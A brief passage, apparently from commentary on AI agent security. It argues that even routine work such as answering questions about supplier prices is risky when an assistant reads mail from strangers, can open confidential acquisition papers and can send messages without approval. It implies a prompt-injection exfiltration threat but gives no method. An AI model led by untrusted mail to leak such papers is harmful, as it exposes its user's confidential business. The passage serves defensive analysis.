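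The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with how companies use them. Even answering a question about supplier prices is not a low-risk task if the assistant reads mail from strangers, can open the papers for an unannounced acquisition and can send messages without asking its user.
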